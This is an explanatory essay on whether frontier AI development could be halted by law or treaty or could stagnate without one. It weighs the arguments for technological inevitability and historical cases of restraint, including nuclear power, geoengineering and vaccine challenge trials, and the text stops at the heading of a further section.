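# Could AI development be halted for good, or stall by itself?

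## What would count as a halt, and what as stagnation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that do things people need thought for, such as answering questions, writing software or proving theorems. Most of the advances since the early 2010s have come from neural networks, programs that developers train by tuning up to billions of adjustable numbers on enormous amounts of data. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, known as frontier AI. The goal they talk about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. A superintelligence would far exceed human abilities.

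Development of such systems could stop in two ways. People could decide to stop it, by law, by treaty or by agreement among developers. Or it could stop without anyone deciding to stop it, because money, hardware or ideas ran short, or because funders stopped believing in it. Arguments about whether AI "can be stopped" often confuse these possibilities with each other and with a third, that development only slows down.

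### Stopping on purpose

A halt is a deliberate stop to the development of more capable AI. People usually say "pause", and the word has caused trouble. In 2023 a group of forecasters, researchers and activists debated the idea online, and Scott Alexander, who summed up the exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, found that they could not agree on what a pause was. He sorted their proposals by type:

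- A simple pause asks every company to stop for a set time. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, had asked for six months.
- A surgical pause waits until just before AI becomes dangerous, then lasts about as long as the leader's head start. If China were two years behind, the West would stop for slightly under two years.
- A regulatory pause lasts until governments have set up an agency and rules.
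- A total stop has no planned end.

The simple and surgical pauses are moratoriums, meaning halts announced as temporary. The total stop is an indefinite halt, meaning one with no fixed end date, though it need not last forever. The regulatory pause is harder to classify because its supporters intend it to be temporary, but it ends when a task is finished, not on a fixed date.

American legislators have proposed a mixed measure of this kind. The House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would forbid companies to train, modify or fine-tune any system above a set size until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. If Congress failed to fund the department, the pause would continue. The bill also includes an explicit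 indefinite halt, a ban on superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

A government can also impose a de facto ban, meaning rules so costly to meet that an activity stops in practice even though it remains legal. Alexander's American examples are nuclear power stations, which companies almost stopped building for decades, and new housing in San Francisco. Extrapolating from these cases, he thought a regulator for AI might slow progress by orders of magnitude or end it. A de facto ban counts as a halt because it results from rules that people chose, even if they did not quite intend the outcome.

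### Stagnation, and what people mistake for it

Stagnation is a decade or more in which AI capabilities barely improve although nothing forbids the work. The definition requires a decade because shorter lulls have been poor guides to later progress. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a survey of the evidence by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, gives two examples. In 2024 many observers thought that training ever-larger language models no longer brought gains, just as developers were learning to train models to reason step by step. At the end of 2025 AI "agents", systems that carry out long chains of actions by themselves, were widely mocked, but a few months later many software engineers found them extremely useful. Even an AI winter, when funding and confidence fall sharply after unmet promises, is not yet stagnation, because research can keep improving through a few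 years of reduced funding.

A slowdown is progress that continues at a clearly lower rate, and some forecasts that sound like stagnation actually describe slowdowns. 80,000 Hours expects the supply of chips, power and researchers to tighten around 2030. It estimates that progress that used to take two years might take three to five if only the growth in computing power slowed, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply. Even at seven years, a decade would bring about three years' worth of progress at the old speed. 80,000 Hours compares three to five years' worth to roughly the gap between GPT-4, the 2023 OpenAI model that could not reliably multiply, and GPT-6 Astra, which solves open problems in mathematics. So a decade of severe slowdown might still bring a change at the lower end of that range. Growth could keep falling after 2030, in which case a decade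 would bring less progress.

Slowdowns can be deliberate too, and most of what AI companies now propose is of this kind. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to improve its models less quickly, adding that "Progress will still seem fast" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), considers how to build AI as well as whether to build it. An Associated Press report quotes him there as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI has proposed a ceiling on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safeguards improved (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). If the safeguards never came, the ceiling would stay fixed and the proposal would amount to a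 halt rather than a slowdown.

Some people want a halt as a first step towards a slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) favours pausing research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. He thinks the slowdown would have to last many years to make the risk very small. He and Amodei both want slower progress but disagree about whether anyone should stop first.

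### What progress is made of

AI improves through more computation and better methods, which both require researchers and money. A ban and a shortage would restrict these inputs at different points.

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute allows a larger network and more data, and performance has risen fairly steadily with each tenfold increase. According to 80,000 Hours, training compute has grown more than fourfold a year since neural networks became the dominant approach in the field. A ban would limit compute by capping the size of a training run or controlling the chips. The House bill sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, about half of what 80,000 Hours' figures imply for GPT-4. A shortage would limit compute by leaving developers unable to buy enough chips or electricity for the next, larger run.

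Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. The compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen about tenfold every two years. Much of this research needs only modest computers, so a ban would affect it mostly indirectly, by depriving researchers of big models to test ideas on. The signs of a shortage would be that new ideas get harder to find and researchers have too few chips for experiments.

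The two rates multiply. Fourfold more compute that goes three times as far gives a twelvefold yearly rise in what the field calls effective compute:

$$4 \times 3 = 12 \text{ per year}, \qquad 12^2 = 144 \text{ over two years.}$$

If training compute stopped growing tomorrow but methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still rise tenfold in two years. That is far below 144-fold, but it would be a slowdown rather than stagnation. Methods would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need compute to find them. Even so, AI would stagnate only if several inputs faltered together for ten years, or if extra input stopped producing extra ability.

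80,000 Hours takes the possibility of vanishing returns seriously. In its strongest case against rapid progress, AI becomes superhuman at well-defined tasks, such as much of coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers and use them to train the model. Long, messy projects can't be checked so quickly. If AI stayed poor at them, companies would eventually run out of tasks to automate, revenue would stop growing, and then investment would too. The article's author, who calls himself a non-expert, thinks AI is already improving at messier work and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above one half.

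Researchers are the third input. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025. Each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so a steady pace needs a workforce that keeps multiplying. A ban would send these people into other fields or to countries that had not joined it, whereas a shortage would mean there were no more talented people to hire.

AI development depends on money to pay for everything else it needs. 80,000 Hours estimates that the leading developers take in about $100 billion a year at current rates, and their income has more than tripled annually for over four years. A ban would remove the prospect of profit from more capable models, while a loss of investor confidence would cut off funding even though the work remained legal.

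A halt does not have to cover every input to AI development. If it stopped large training runs but factories kept making better chips, unused computing capacity would build up and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the halt ended. People who study pauses call this a compute overhang, and it was one of the main objections to the six-month pause debated in 2023.

### Ten years, fifty years, a thousand

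"Technology cannot be stopped for long" could mean at least three things, depending on whether "long" is ten years, fifty or a thousand.

Policy usually works on a scale of ten years, and some doubters have come to think a delay of that length is possible. David Manheim, who favoured regulation in the 2023 debate, came out of it mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, which he had previously thought less likely. The record of modern bans goes back about fifty years, roughly the age of the oldest modern arms-control treaties. Alexander could imagine a total stop that delayed AI by "a few decades". He also tried an online forecasting model that predicted transformative AI by 2040 under its standard settings. When he restricted computing power in the model as much as he could, the date moved only to 2070. This was one person adjusting one model, and the dates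 are now old, but it shows how long a delay a sceptic of permanent bans may still accept. There is no comparable evidence about a thousand-year halt, only guesses about how institutions survive.

A ban that lasted fifty years would show that a ten-year ban is possible, but not that a 200-year ban is. Conversely, anything that makes a ten-year halt impossible also rules out a longer one, but a reason to expect a halt to collapse after forty years doesn't rule out a ten-year halt. The best-known argument against a lasting ban, that people will one day be able to train powerful AI on a laptop, is of this last kind. It may well be right about the next century and still not help a government decide what to do in the next decade.

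### Invention, spread and use

People who say that a technology was or was not stopped may also be referring to different stages of its development and use. Stopping invention means that nobody develops the technology or a more powerful version of it. Stopping spread means that those who have it keep others from getting it. Stopping use means that a society gives up something it knows how to make.

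In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe took nuclear weapons as proof that pauses fail, because many countries built them. Manheim took them as evidence that pauses can work, because treaties limited arsenals and fewer countries built them than otherwise would have. Both were right about the spread of nuclear weapons, which was limited but not stopped. Their invention was not prevented, since the United States built the bomb within a few years of deciding to. As for their use, no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

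A halt, as defined above, concerns the invention of new AI. Most proposed halts would leave existing systems in use. In the 2023 debate there was some agreement that smaller models and new uses of existing ones should stay legal, perhaps under a regulator. The House bill would forbid the deployment of unreleased systems, but The Standard lists no duty to withdraw models already on the market. Spread matters too, because a trained model is a file that can be stolen or leaked. A country that never invented anything could therefore end up with frontier AI that may have cost billions to train. Stagnation also concerns invention. Firms could go on finding uses for AI for years after the models had stopped improving, so widespread use would not show that progress continued.

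### The position in late 2026

AI is neither halted nor stagnant by any of these definitions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to 80,000 Hours, that length doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. The best models have passed 16 hours, the limit of METR's original scale, though at 80% reliability they manage only tasks of about three hours. WPXI reports that METR, after looking at Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

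OpenAI paused its own training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed one of its own training runs for at least six weeks. As of early December, no government is known to have imposed a general halt. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills against superintelligence in the United States and the United Kingdom. The American bill has not become law, and a Trump administration executive order rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced the Senate version, plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

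That leaves two claims to test. The first is that no halt can last, because profit, rivalry between states and ever-cheaper training would undo any ban. Saying that no halt could last ten years is much bolder than saying that none could last a thousand. The second is that AI could realistically stall for a decade even with no law restricting it. Neither claim depends on the other. If both are true, scarcity or disbelief in AI might stall its development even though governments could not halt it for good.

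## Why do many people think technological progress cannot be stopped for long?

Most people who doubt that a halt could last are applying a general view about technology to AI. This view, which philosophers and historians call technological determinism, is that technology develops largely by its own logic and that societies adapt to it more than they direct it. Mild determinists accept that people can delay an invention or change its form, while strict ones think people have very little influence even over its timing or form.

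### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the most sweeping version. According to EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, an encyclopaedia entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, his hypothesis is that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". An earlier wording on the EA Forum covered only "all important basic capabilities", which is easier to defend because nobody need expect the pointless ones to arrive. In outline:

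$$\text{development efforts continue} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every possible capability eventually arrives.}$$

The conjecture applies only if development efforts continue, and a halt is an attempt to stop them. Anyone who cites the conjecture against a halt therefore has to add the claim that the efforts will continue. Leaving that claim out assumes the conclusion, because whether the efforts will continue is what the two sides disagree about.

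A defender could reply that "efforts" means science and engineering as a whole. Nobody proposes to stop all of that, so the condition would still hold under a ban on AI alone and, by the conjecture, AI would still arrive. This reading is somewhat plausible, because chips, mathematics and brain science would keep improving during a halt and would make AI easier to build. But it also makes the conjecture a much bolder claim, that people will sooner or later obtain even the one thing they have agreed not to work on. General progress doesn't guarantee that, because somebody would still have to take the last steps, in secret or after the ban had lapsed. Whether anybody would depends on enforcement and cost, which the conjecture doesn't address.

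The conjecture also includes no date by which a technology must arrive. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom asks people who doubt that some difficult technology will ever come, "Not even in fifty years? Two hundred years? Ten thousand years?" A government considering a ten-year ban can therefore accept the whole conjecture and still go ahead. No finite period of history could refute it either, because a capability that hasn't arrived might still arrive later.

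### Simultaneous invention

Determinists get much of their evidence from inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of them in an article called "Are Inventions Inevitable?". They had searched biographies, letters and notebooks for the years 1420 to 1901 (Kelly, 2010, *Convergence*). Five inventors had claims to the steamboat, and at least six men said they had independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

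*Social Change*, a 1924 review, sets out the theory Ogburn offered with the list. Human bodies have hardly changed since before the last ice age, so better brains cannot explain why inventions multiply. He concluded that the accumulated stock of materials and ideas must explain it, and that once the stock contains all the parts of an invention, somebody will put them together.

The sociologist Robert Merton took this further and held that every discovery is in principle a "multiple", meaning that several people make it independently. He thought that even when only one person is known to have made a discovery, others would have made it if that person had failed. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a commentary on Merton, cites the eighteenth-century English scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of his discoveries were unknown after his death, and other people made them again. Merton still valued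 genius, because he thought a genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who between them would make the same discoveries without him.

This is good evidence that no single inventor is necessary. It suggests that if one AI company withdrew, others would make most of the same advances, perhaps somewhat later. It is much weaker evidence about a halt that applies to everyone, for reasons Merton himself explained.

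*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) argues that a discovery is inevitable only if the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. Merton was worried about funding agencies that wanted to save money by giving only one grant per problem. He pointed out that historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many investigators a discovery needs. If funders kept cutting the number, he wrote, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

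A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this condition matters. Suppose 200 people look for a discovery during a decade, and each has a 1% chance of making it. The expected number of independent discoverers, $\lambda$, is then 2. If the searchers work independently, the number who succeed roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, and the chance that nobody succeeds is

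$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda} = e^{-2} \approx 14\%.$$

The chance that at least two people succeed is about 59%, so a historian would see many multiples. If a ban or a budget cut removes nine in ten searchers, the expected number of successes falls to 0.2, and the chance that nobody succeeds in the decade rises to about 82%. But if the remaining twenty people keep looking for a hundred years, the expected number returns to 2 and the chance that nobody succeeds falls back to 14%. A ban that stops most searchers can therefore have a good chance of delaying a discovery by ten years but a poor chance of delaying it by a hundred. In practice, success in the later decades would be more likely than this calculation assumes, because better tools improve each searcher's chances.

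Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for discoveries made independently more than once. They counted two papers as versions of the same discovery if both independently displaced the same older paper, so that later scientists cited the new work instead of the old. Such discoveries were common, which supports Merton's main argument, but more of them had many discoverers than his Poisson model predicts. This could happen if some problems are much easier than others or attract far more people. In that case, more discoveries would be missed altogether than the model predicts for the same average number of discoverers.

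AI is a crowded field today, with thousands of well-paid researchers working on similar problems, which is a reason to expect duplicate discoveries for as long as the work is legal and funded. But lists of duplicate discoveries include only things that people found, mostly where the research wasn't forbidden. They don't show how quickly discoveries are made when research is banned or unfunded.

### Selection by competition

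A better argument against lasting bans is that competition pushes societies to adopt useful technologies. Suppose two states are rivals and only one adopts better ships, looms or guns. The adopter becomes richer or better armed, and can then conquer its rival, take over its markets or frighten it into copying. After this has happened enough times, nearly every surviving society uses the technology, whatever its people would have preferred.

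The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that military and economic competition narrow the paths along which societies and their technologies can develop, a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. Bostrom similarly says that in the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped its growth, others kept growing until they could invade it or force it to reform.

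Dafoe also suggests that determinists and their critics often talk past each other because they work at different scales. A historian who follows one laboratory for five years sees choices, quarrels and accidents, while somebody who compares continents over five centuries sees convergence. Both can be right, and if they are, competition is a better guide to the next few centuries than to the next ten years.

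The mechanism depends on several conditions, most obviously a strong rival near enough to exploit its lead. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, gives the example of the peoples of Mesoamerica, who put wheels on children's toys but built no carts. The Maya laid paved roads, one more than sixty miles long, and carried goods along them without wheels. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows themselves. He concludes that societies with the same ingredients can choose different technologies.

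The case also fits Dafoe's mechanism, because none of the neighbours had carts before the Spanish arrived either, so a people without them lost nothing to a rival. Another of Drago's examples also fits this selection mechanism. He writes that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states because they lacked the kind of competition that produces them. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects surprising differences between premodern societies' technologies, treats them as evidence that more paths were open than people assume, but also addresses doubts about their relevance to the modern era. Modern states trade, travel and spy on each other, so a country today is hardly likely to lack a technology just because it has never met anyone who uses it.

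The advantage must also be large and come quickly, and there must be no other way to get nearly the same benefit. A country that loses half a per cent of its income by refusing a technology may survive for centuries. The refusal itself must also cause the damage. States lose wars and markets for many reasons, and *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing. A history that attributes every victory to the better gun is therefore not an independent test of the theory.

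Selection also explains the spread of a technology better than its invention. Rivals can't punish a country for lacking a machine that nobody has built. Competition drives invention only when states or firms foresee an advantage and race to get it first. They clearly foresee one from AI, or think they do, so this condition currently holds. It would stop holding if they came to think that better AI was useless or would destroy its owner.

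Finally, the competition argument requires somebody to remain outside the agreement. Bostrom describes an exception he calls a singleton, a world order with only one independent decision-maker at the highest level. It would have no outside competitor, and new means of surveillance might protect it against revolt from within. A world government would be hard to establish, but selection would also fail for a single technology if every country able to build it joined one treaty and kept to it. The argument then depends on whether countries would join and comply.

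*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that determinists treat humanity's present inability to act together as permanent. Kulveit thinks the trend is towards more deliberate action on a large scale, and Bostrom too sees a long movement from tribes to nations to bodies such as the European Union. That movement took thousands of years, though, so a binding world agreement is more believable in the distant future than in time to stop the current generation of AI companies.

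### The case that Mechanize makes about AI

In *The future of AI is already written*, three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, bring these arguments together (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom. In their view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides.

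They first cite cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. The founders quote Merton's remark that discoveries made only once need special explanation, but leave out his condition that enough people must be looking.

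The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, monumental buildings and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer from this that a problem often has only one efficient solution. Drago's example of toy wheels directly challenges this inference, since the Aztecs were among the peoples who had no carts.

Their example from AI itself is GPT-4. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. This short gap shows how fast invention follows when companies are eager and nobody stops them, but a halt would change those conditions. Drago adds that even the eagerness resulted from choices. Google published the design behind modern language models when it could have kept it secret, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors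 expected no return. He thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can measure this effect, but if he is even partly right, different decisions could have delayed general AI by years.

Barnett and colleagues know that some technologies look like exceptions. Regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, they say, because coal, gas and other fuels were available as substitutes. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and the world has refused it for only about one generation. So they settle on a narrower claim: people cannot keep from developing a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Their evidence for it is a series of failed controls:

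- Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing, but Protestantism kept growing.
- Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad.
- In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.
- Many countries built and kept nuclear weapons despite efforts to limit them.

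In all these cases, governments were trying to control the spread or use of a technology that already existed, not its invention. The cases support the view that a powerful technology is hard to contain once somebody has it, but they are weaker evidence that nobody can stop the next, more powerful AI model from being built. Of the founders' own examples, cloning comes closest to that situation, and the ban on it has so far held.

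The founders' exception for substitutes may also be wider than they intend. People can create a substitute on purpose and so make a technology easier to give up, whereas the founders treat substitutes as something a society either has or lacks. Drago points to renewable energy, which could not compete with coal until governments subsidised it and investors and engineers spent years improving it. For frontier AI, the substitute might be the models that already exist, or systems built to help workers rather than replace them. Barnett and colleagues reply that systems which need a person will always lose to systems that don't, since a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. That is a strong argument about a free market, but a law against the robots would change the comparison, at least in the countries that enforced it.

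Drago's strongest objection is that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable, because if a technology never arrives, defenders of the position can say that the technology's advantage was not decisive. He has a point about how Mechanize's founders handle cloning and nuclear power, but they have committed themselves in advance on AI. They say that AI is decisive and that a nation which declines it "will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world", so a lasting halt would prove at least one of their claims wrong.

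Even so, most proposed halts would leave existing models in use, so a country that halted would give up only the improvement that its rivals' newer models offered over existing ones. If that improvement turned out to be huge, the pressure to restart would be too. But the country would not fall behind rivals that had also halted.

Barnett and colleagues are also less opposed to a temporary halt than their essay's title suggests. They write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", but they accept that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible, and they set no limit on how long a delay could last. Someone who wanted to stop AI for twenty years could accept all of their historical argument and disagree only about whether a twenty-year delay is worthwhile.

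### Who benefits from calling it inevitable

Some critics focus more on who benefits from the claim that technological progress cannot be stopped than on whether it is true. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* points out that forecasters who announce an unavoidable future can earn lecture fees and book contracts, while their audience gets the comfort of thinking somebody has already scripted the future. It gives household refrigerators as an example of an outcome that only looks inevitable, and says they run on electric motors instead of burning gas because of the power industry's influence over consumers decades ago.

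Drago makes the same accusation against AI developers. His word "technocalvinism" refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before anyone is born. If technology is predestined, nobody is to blame for building it. The belief also helps with recruitment, because an engineer with doubts may join a company if they think the work will happen anyway. The Mechanize essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job. Drago thinks this shows that Mechanize does not truly believe the outcome is inevitable, because people who did would not need to recruit anyone for it.

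That last inference is hasty. Barnett and colleagues say that the remaining choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, and hiring engineers is a sensible way to hasten it. But this reply weakens their case, because if extra engineers bring automation sooner, having fewer would delay it, so the timing is partly a matter of choice.

A claim can benefit the people who make it and still be true, but their interest is a reason to check their examples. Here, the examples are failed attempts to control technologies that already existed. Saying that progress is inevitable can also help make it so. A developer who believes that a rival will build the system regardless sees no point in holding back. If every developer reasons this way, they all carry on, and each can point to the others as proof. Because this result depends on developers' expectations rather than on physics,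 it could change if they or their governments came to expect restraint from each other, though that would be foolish without some way to check.

### Which premises history can test

Historians can check whether societies have given up technologies they valued, for how long, and whether they then lost ground to rivals that had kept the technology. The most informative cases are societies with strong rivals nearby, because an isolated society can refuse almost any technology without suffering much.

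Researchers can test Merton's condition in a similar way, by checking whether the same results appeared elsewhere within a few years after a line of research lost its funding or permission. Testing Mechanize's narrower claim takes more care, because people may call a technology decisive only after a ban on it has failed. Researchers therefore have to judge the size of the advantage by what governments and firms believed when they imposed the ban.

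Mechanize's founders think the next generation of AI would give an overwhelming advantage to a country that broke a halt. Their argument depends more on this forecast than on the history of printing presses or looms, and we cannot determine from past technologies how large the advantage would be.

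## Have societies ever given up a valuable technology, and for how long?

Several countries with strong rivals have given up technologies they expected to be valuable, and some have stayed away from them for decades. The usual starting point for this history is a set of case studies from AI Impacts, a small organisation that researches how AI may develop. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that people had a large incentive to pursue but held back from because of ethical concerns or risks to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that he has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

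### Nuclear power

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to produce about 56% of American electricity by 2000. They have produced about 20% since the late 1980s. Between 1979 and 2012 American companies started no reactors that they later finished. This was a de facto ban, since national law never forbade new plants.

According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), opposition to nuclear power began with local protests, which stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and grew into national organisations. These organisations never won a national ban, even after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says plants begun in the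 late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Construction also slowed down. According to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, companies needed 40–60 months for the plants they completed in the 1960s, but usually 150–200 months for similar reactors by the end of the 1970s.

Many of the cost figures come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which collected data on 349 reactors. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objected that the study left out interest and used data selectively, for example by ignoring problems with the French figures. Leaving out interest probably makes the American rise look too small, because a plant that takes three times as long to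 build accrues interest for longer. The doubts about France matter more, since people often cite its cheaper reactors as proof that American rules caused the rise. Recent plants in France and Finland have also run far over budget under other regulators, so the American regulator, the NRC, is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AI Impacts itself is unsure whether anyone meant the rules to stop construction.

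To estimate what the United States gave up, AI Impacts assumes that better rules would make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) cheaper than coal, and that a fifth of the country's 4 billion MWh a year would switch:

$$0.2 \times 4 \text{ billion MWh} \times \$20 = \$16 \text{ billion a year.}$$

Replacing that much coal would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution. But AI Impacts finds almost no direct saving over natural gas, which largely replaced coal in American power stations after 2010. By then, electricity companies were therefore giving up little money. Most of the loss fell on people who breathed the polluted air.

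Germany and Italy gave up nuclear power more openly. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine, and Italy shut its four plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected the plan. Germany started no new plants after 1982. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, its government announced a three-month moratorium on its older reactors. This turned into a complete phase-out, and the last plants closed in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants cost $3.4 billion a year, including climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths, while the benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion. Neighbouring France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, but neither Italy nor Germany fell so far behind that it had to copy France.

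American restraint on nuclear power is now weakening. In March 2026 the NRC approved construction of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming, the first commercial reactor it had approved in nearly a decade (Power Magazine, *A Historic First*). By May TerraPower and Kairos Power had both begun nuclear construction (Richards, *US Nuclear Energy Project Tracker Update May 2026*), and by the end of September the NRC had also approved a small reactor in Tennessee (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). Kairos plans to sell its power to Google for data centres, so demand from AI is helping to end one of the longer cases of restraint. California has barred new plants since 1976, but the American Nuclear Society reported in February that a bill there would in effect repeal the moratorium.

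American companies have started and finished only two nuclear reactors since 1978, both at Vogtle in Georgia and both begun in 2013. Canary Media puts the latest break in American nuclear construction at only 777 days, but it is apparently counting from the end of work on those two.

The world as a whole never gave up nuclear power. *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), from the industry's own World Nuclear Association, reports that reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025. Some newer reactors, however, follow designs from the 1960s. China's experimental molten-salt reactor is based on one that American scientists ran from 1965 to 1969, and its pebble-bed reactor on a German one from 1967. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its first permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in almost six decades (*NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly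 60 Years*, 2026). Restraint in a few leading countries seems to have slowed invention elsewhere too, but the old designs were still available when opinion changed.

### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet's environment to counteract climate change. In the most discussed version, aircraft would spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

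No single country or company could collect more than a small part of that. AI Impacts estimates that a large country might gain about $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with levees, and an oil company would barely profit. Anyone able to act therefore stood to gain perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of the total.

Scientists were the first to hold back on geoengineering. People were already discussing it in 1974, but a taboo kept publications to one or two papers a year for about three decades, until a single prestigious scientist, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, broke it in 2006. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

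Outdoor experiments have met more resistance. A British team cancelled one in 2012, and its lead scientist blamed both the public dispute and a conflict of interest over a patent. Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over Sweden in 2021 that would have released no particles. They put it on hold after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people of the region. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Opponents argue that nobody has shown such experiments to be safe, but this is hard to show without running some.

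This restraint is weakening too. An American start-up has released a few grams of sulphur at a time from balloons, and in 2025 a British government research agency offered money for small outdoor experiments. The rules remain unsettled, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes the European Union's approach as mixed. No government has tried geoengineering on a large scale, but none has yet lost much by waiting, because the damage from warming is still modest compared with what scientists expect later. The restraint will be harder to maintain if that damage grows.

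### Human challenge trials

Ethics committees have slowed human challenge trials, in which doctors test a vaccine by infecting volunteers on purpose, but have not stopped them. A challenge trial takes about two months and needs fewer people than an ordinary trial, in which doctors give the vaccine to thousands and wait to see how many catch the disease. After scandals that included a study infecting mentally disabled children with hepatitis, the US Congress passed a law in 1974 that created these committees, called institutional review boards, to decide whether medical studies are ethical. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, but completed none for COVID-19 until regulators had approved several vaccines.

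AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that these trials could have made COVID-19 vaccines available two months earlier. It assumes that the pandemic would have been two months shorter and that its costs were spread evenly over 25 months, so the trials would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and roughly 100,000 lives in the United States alone. Comparing death rates before and after vaccination instead gives only about 20,000 lives saved over the same two months.

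Both figures assume that preparations could have been complete by July 2020, although AI Impacts says elsewhere that preparation takes at least eight months. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so eight months of preparation would have lasted until September, and a two-month trial would have ended in November, when the ordinary trials did. A more favourable study, described in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, puts the time saved at between one and eight months. But Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2020), an opinion piece, pointed out that about 100,000 people a day were testing positive worldwide, easily enough for an ordinary trial. Society may therefore have given up much less than the estimated trillions by not using challenge trials.

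### Why people held back

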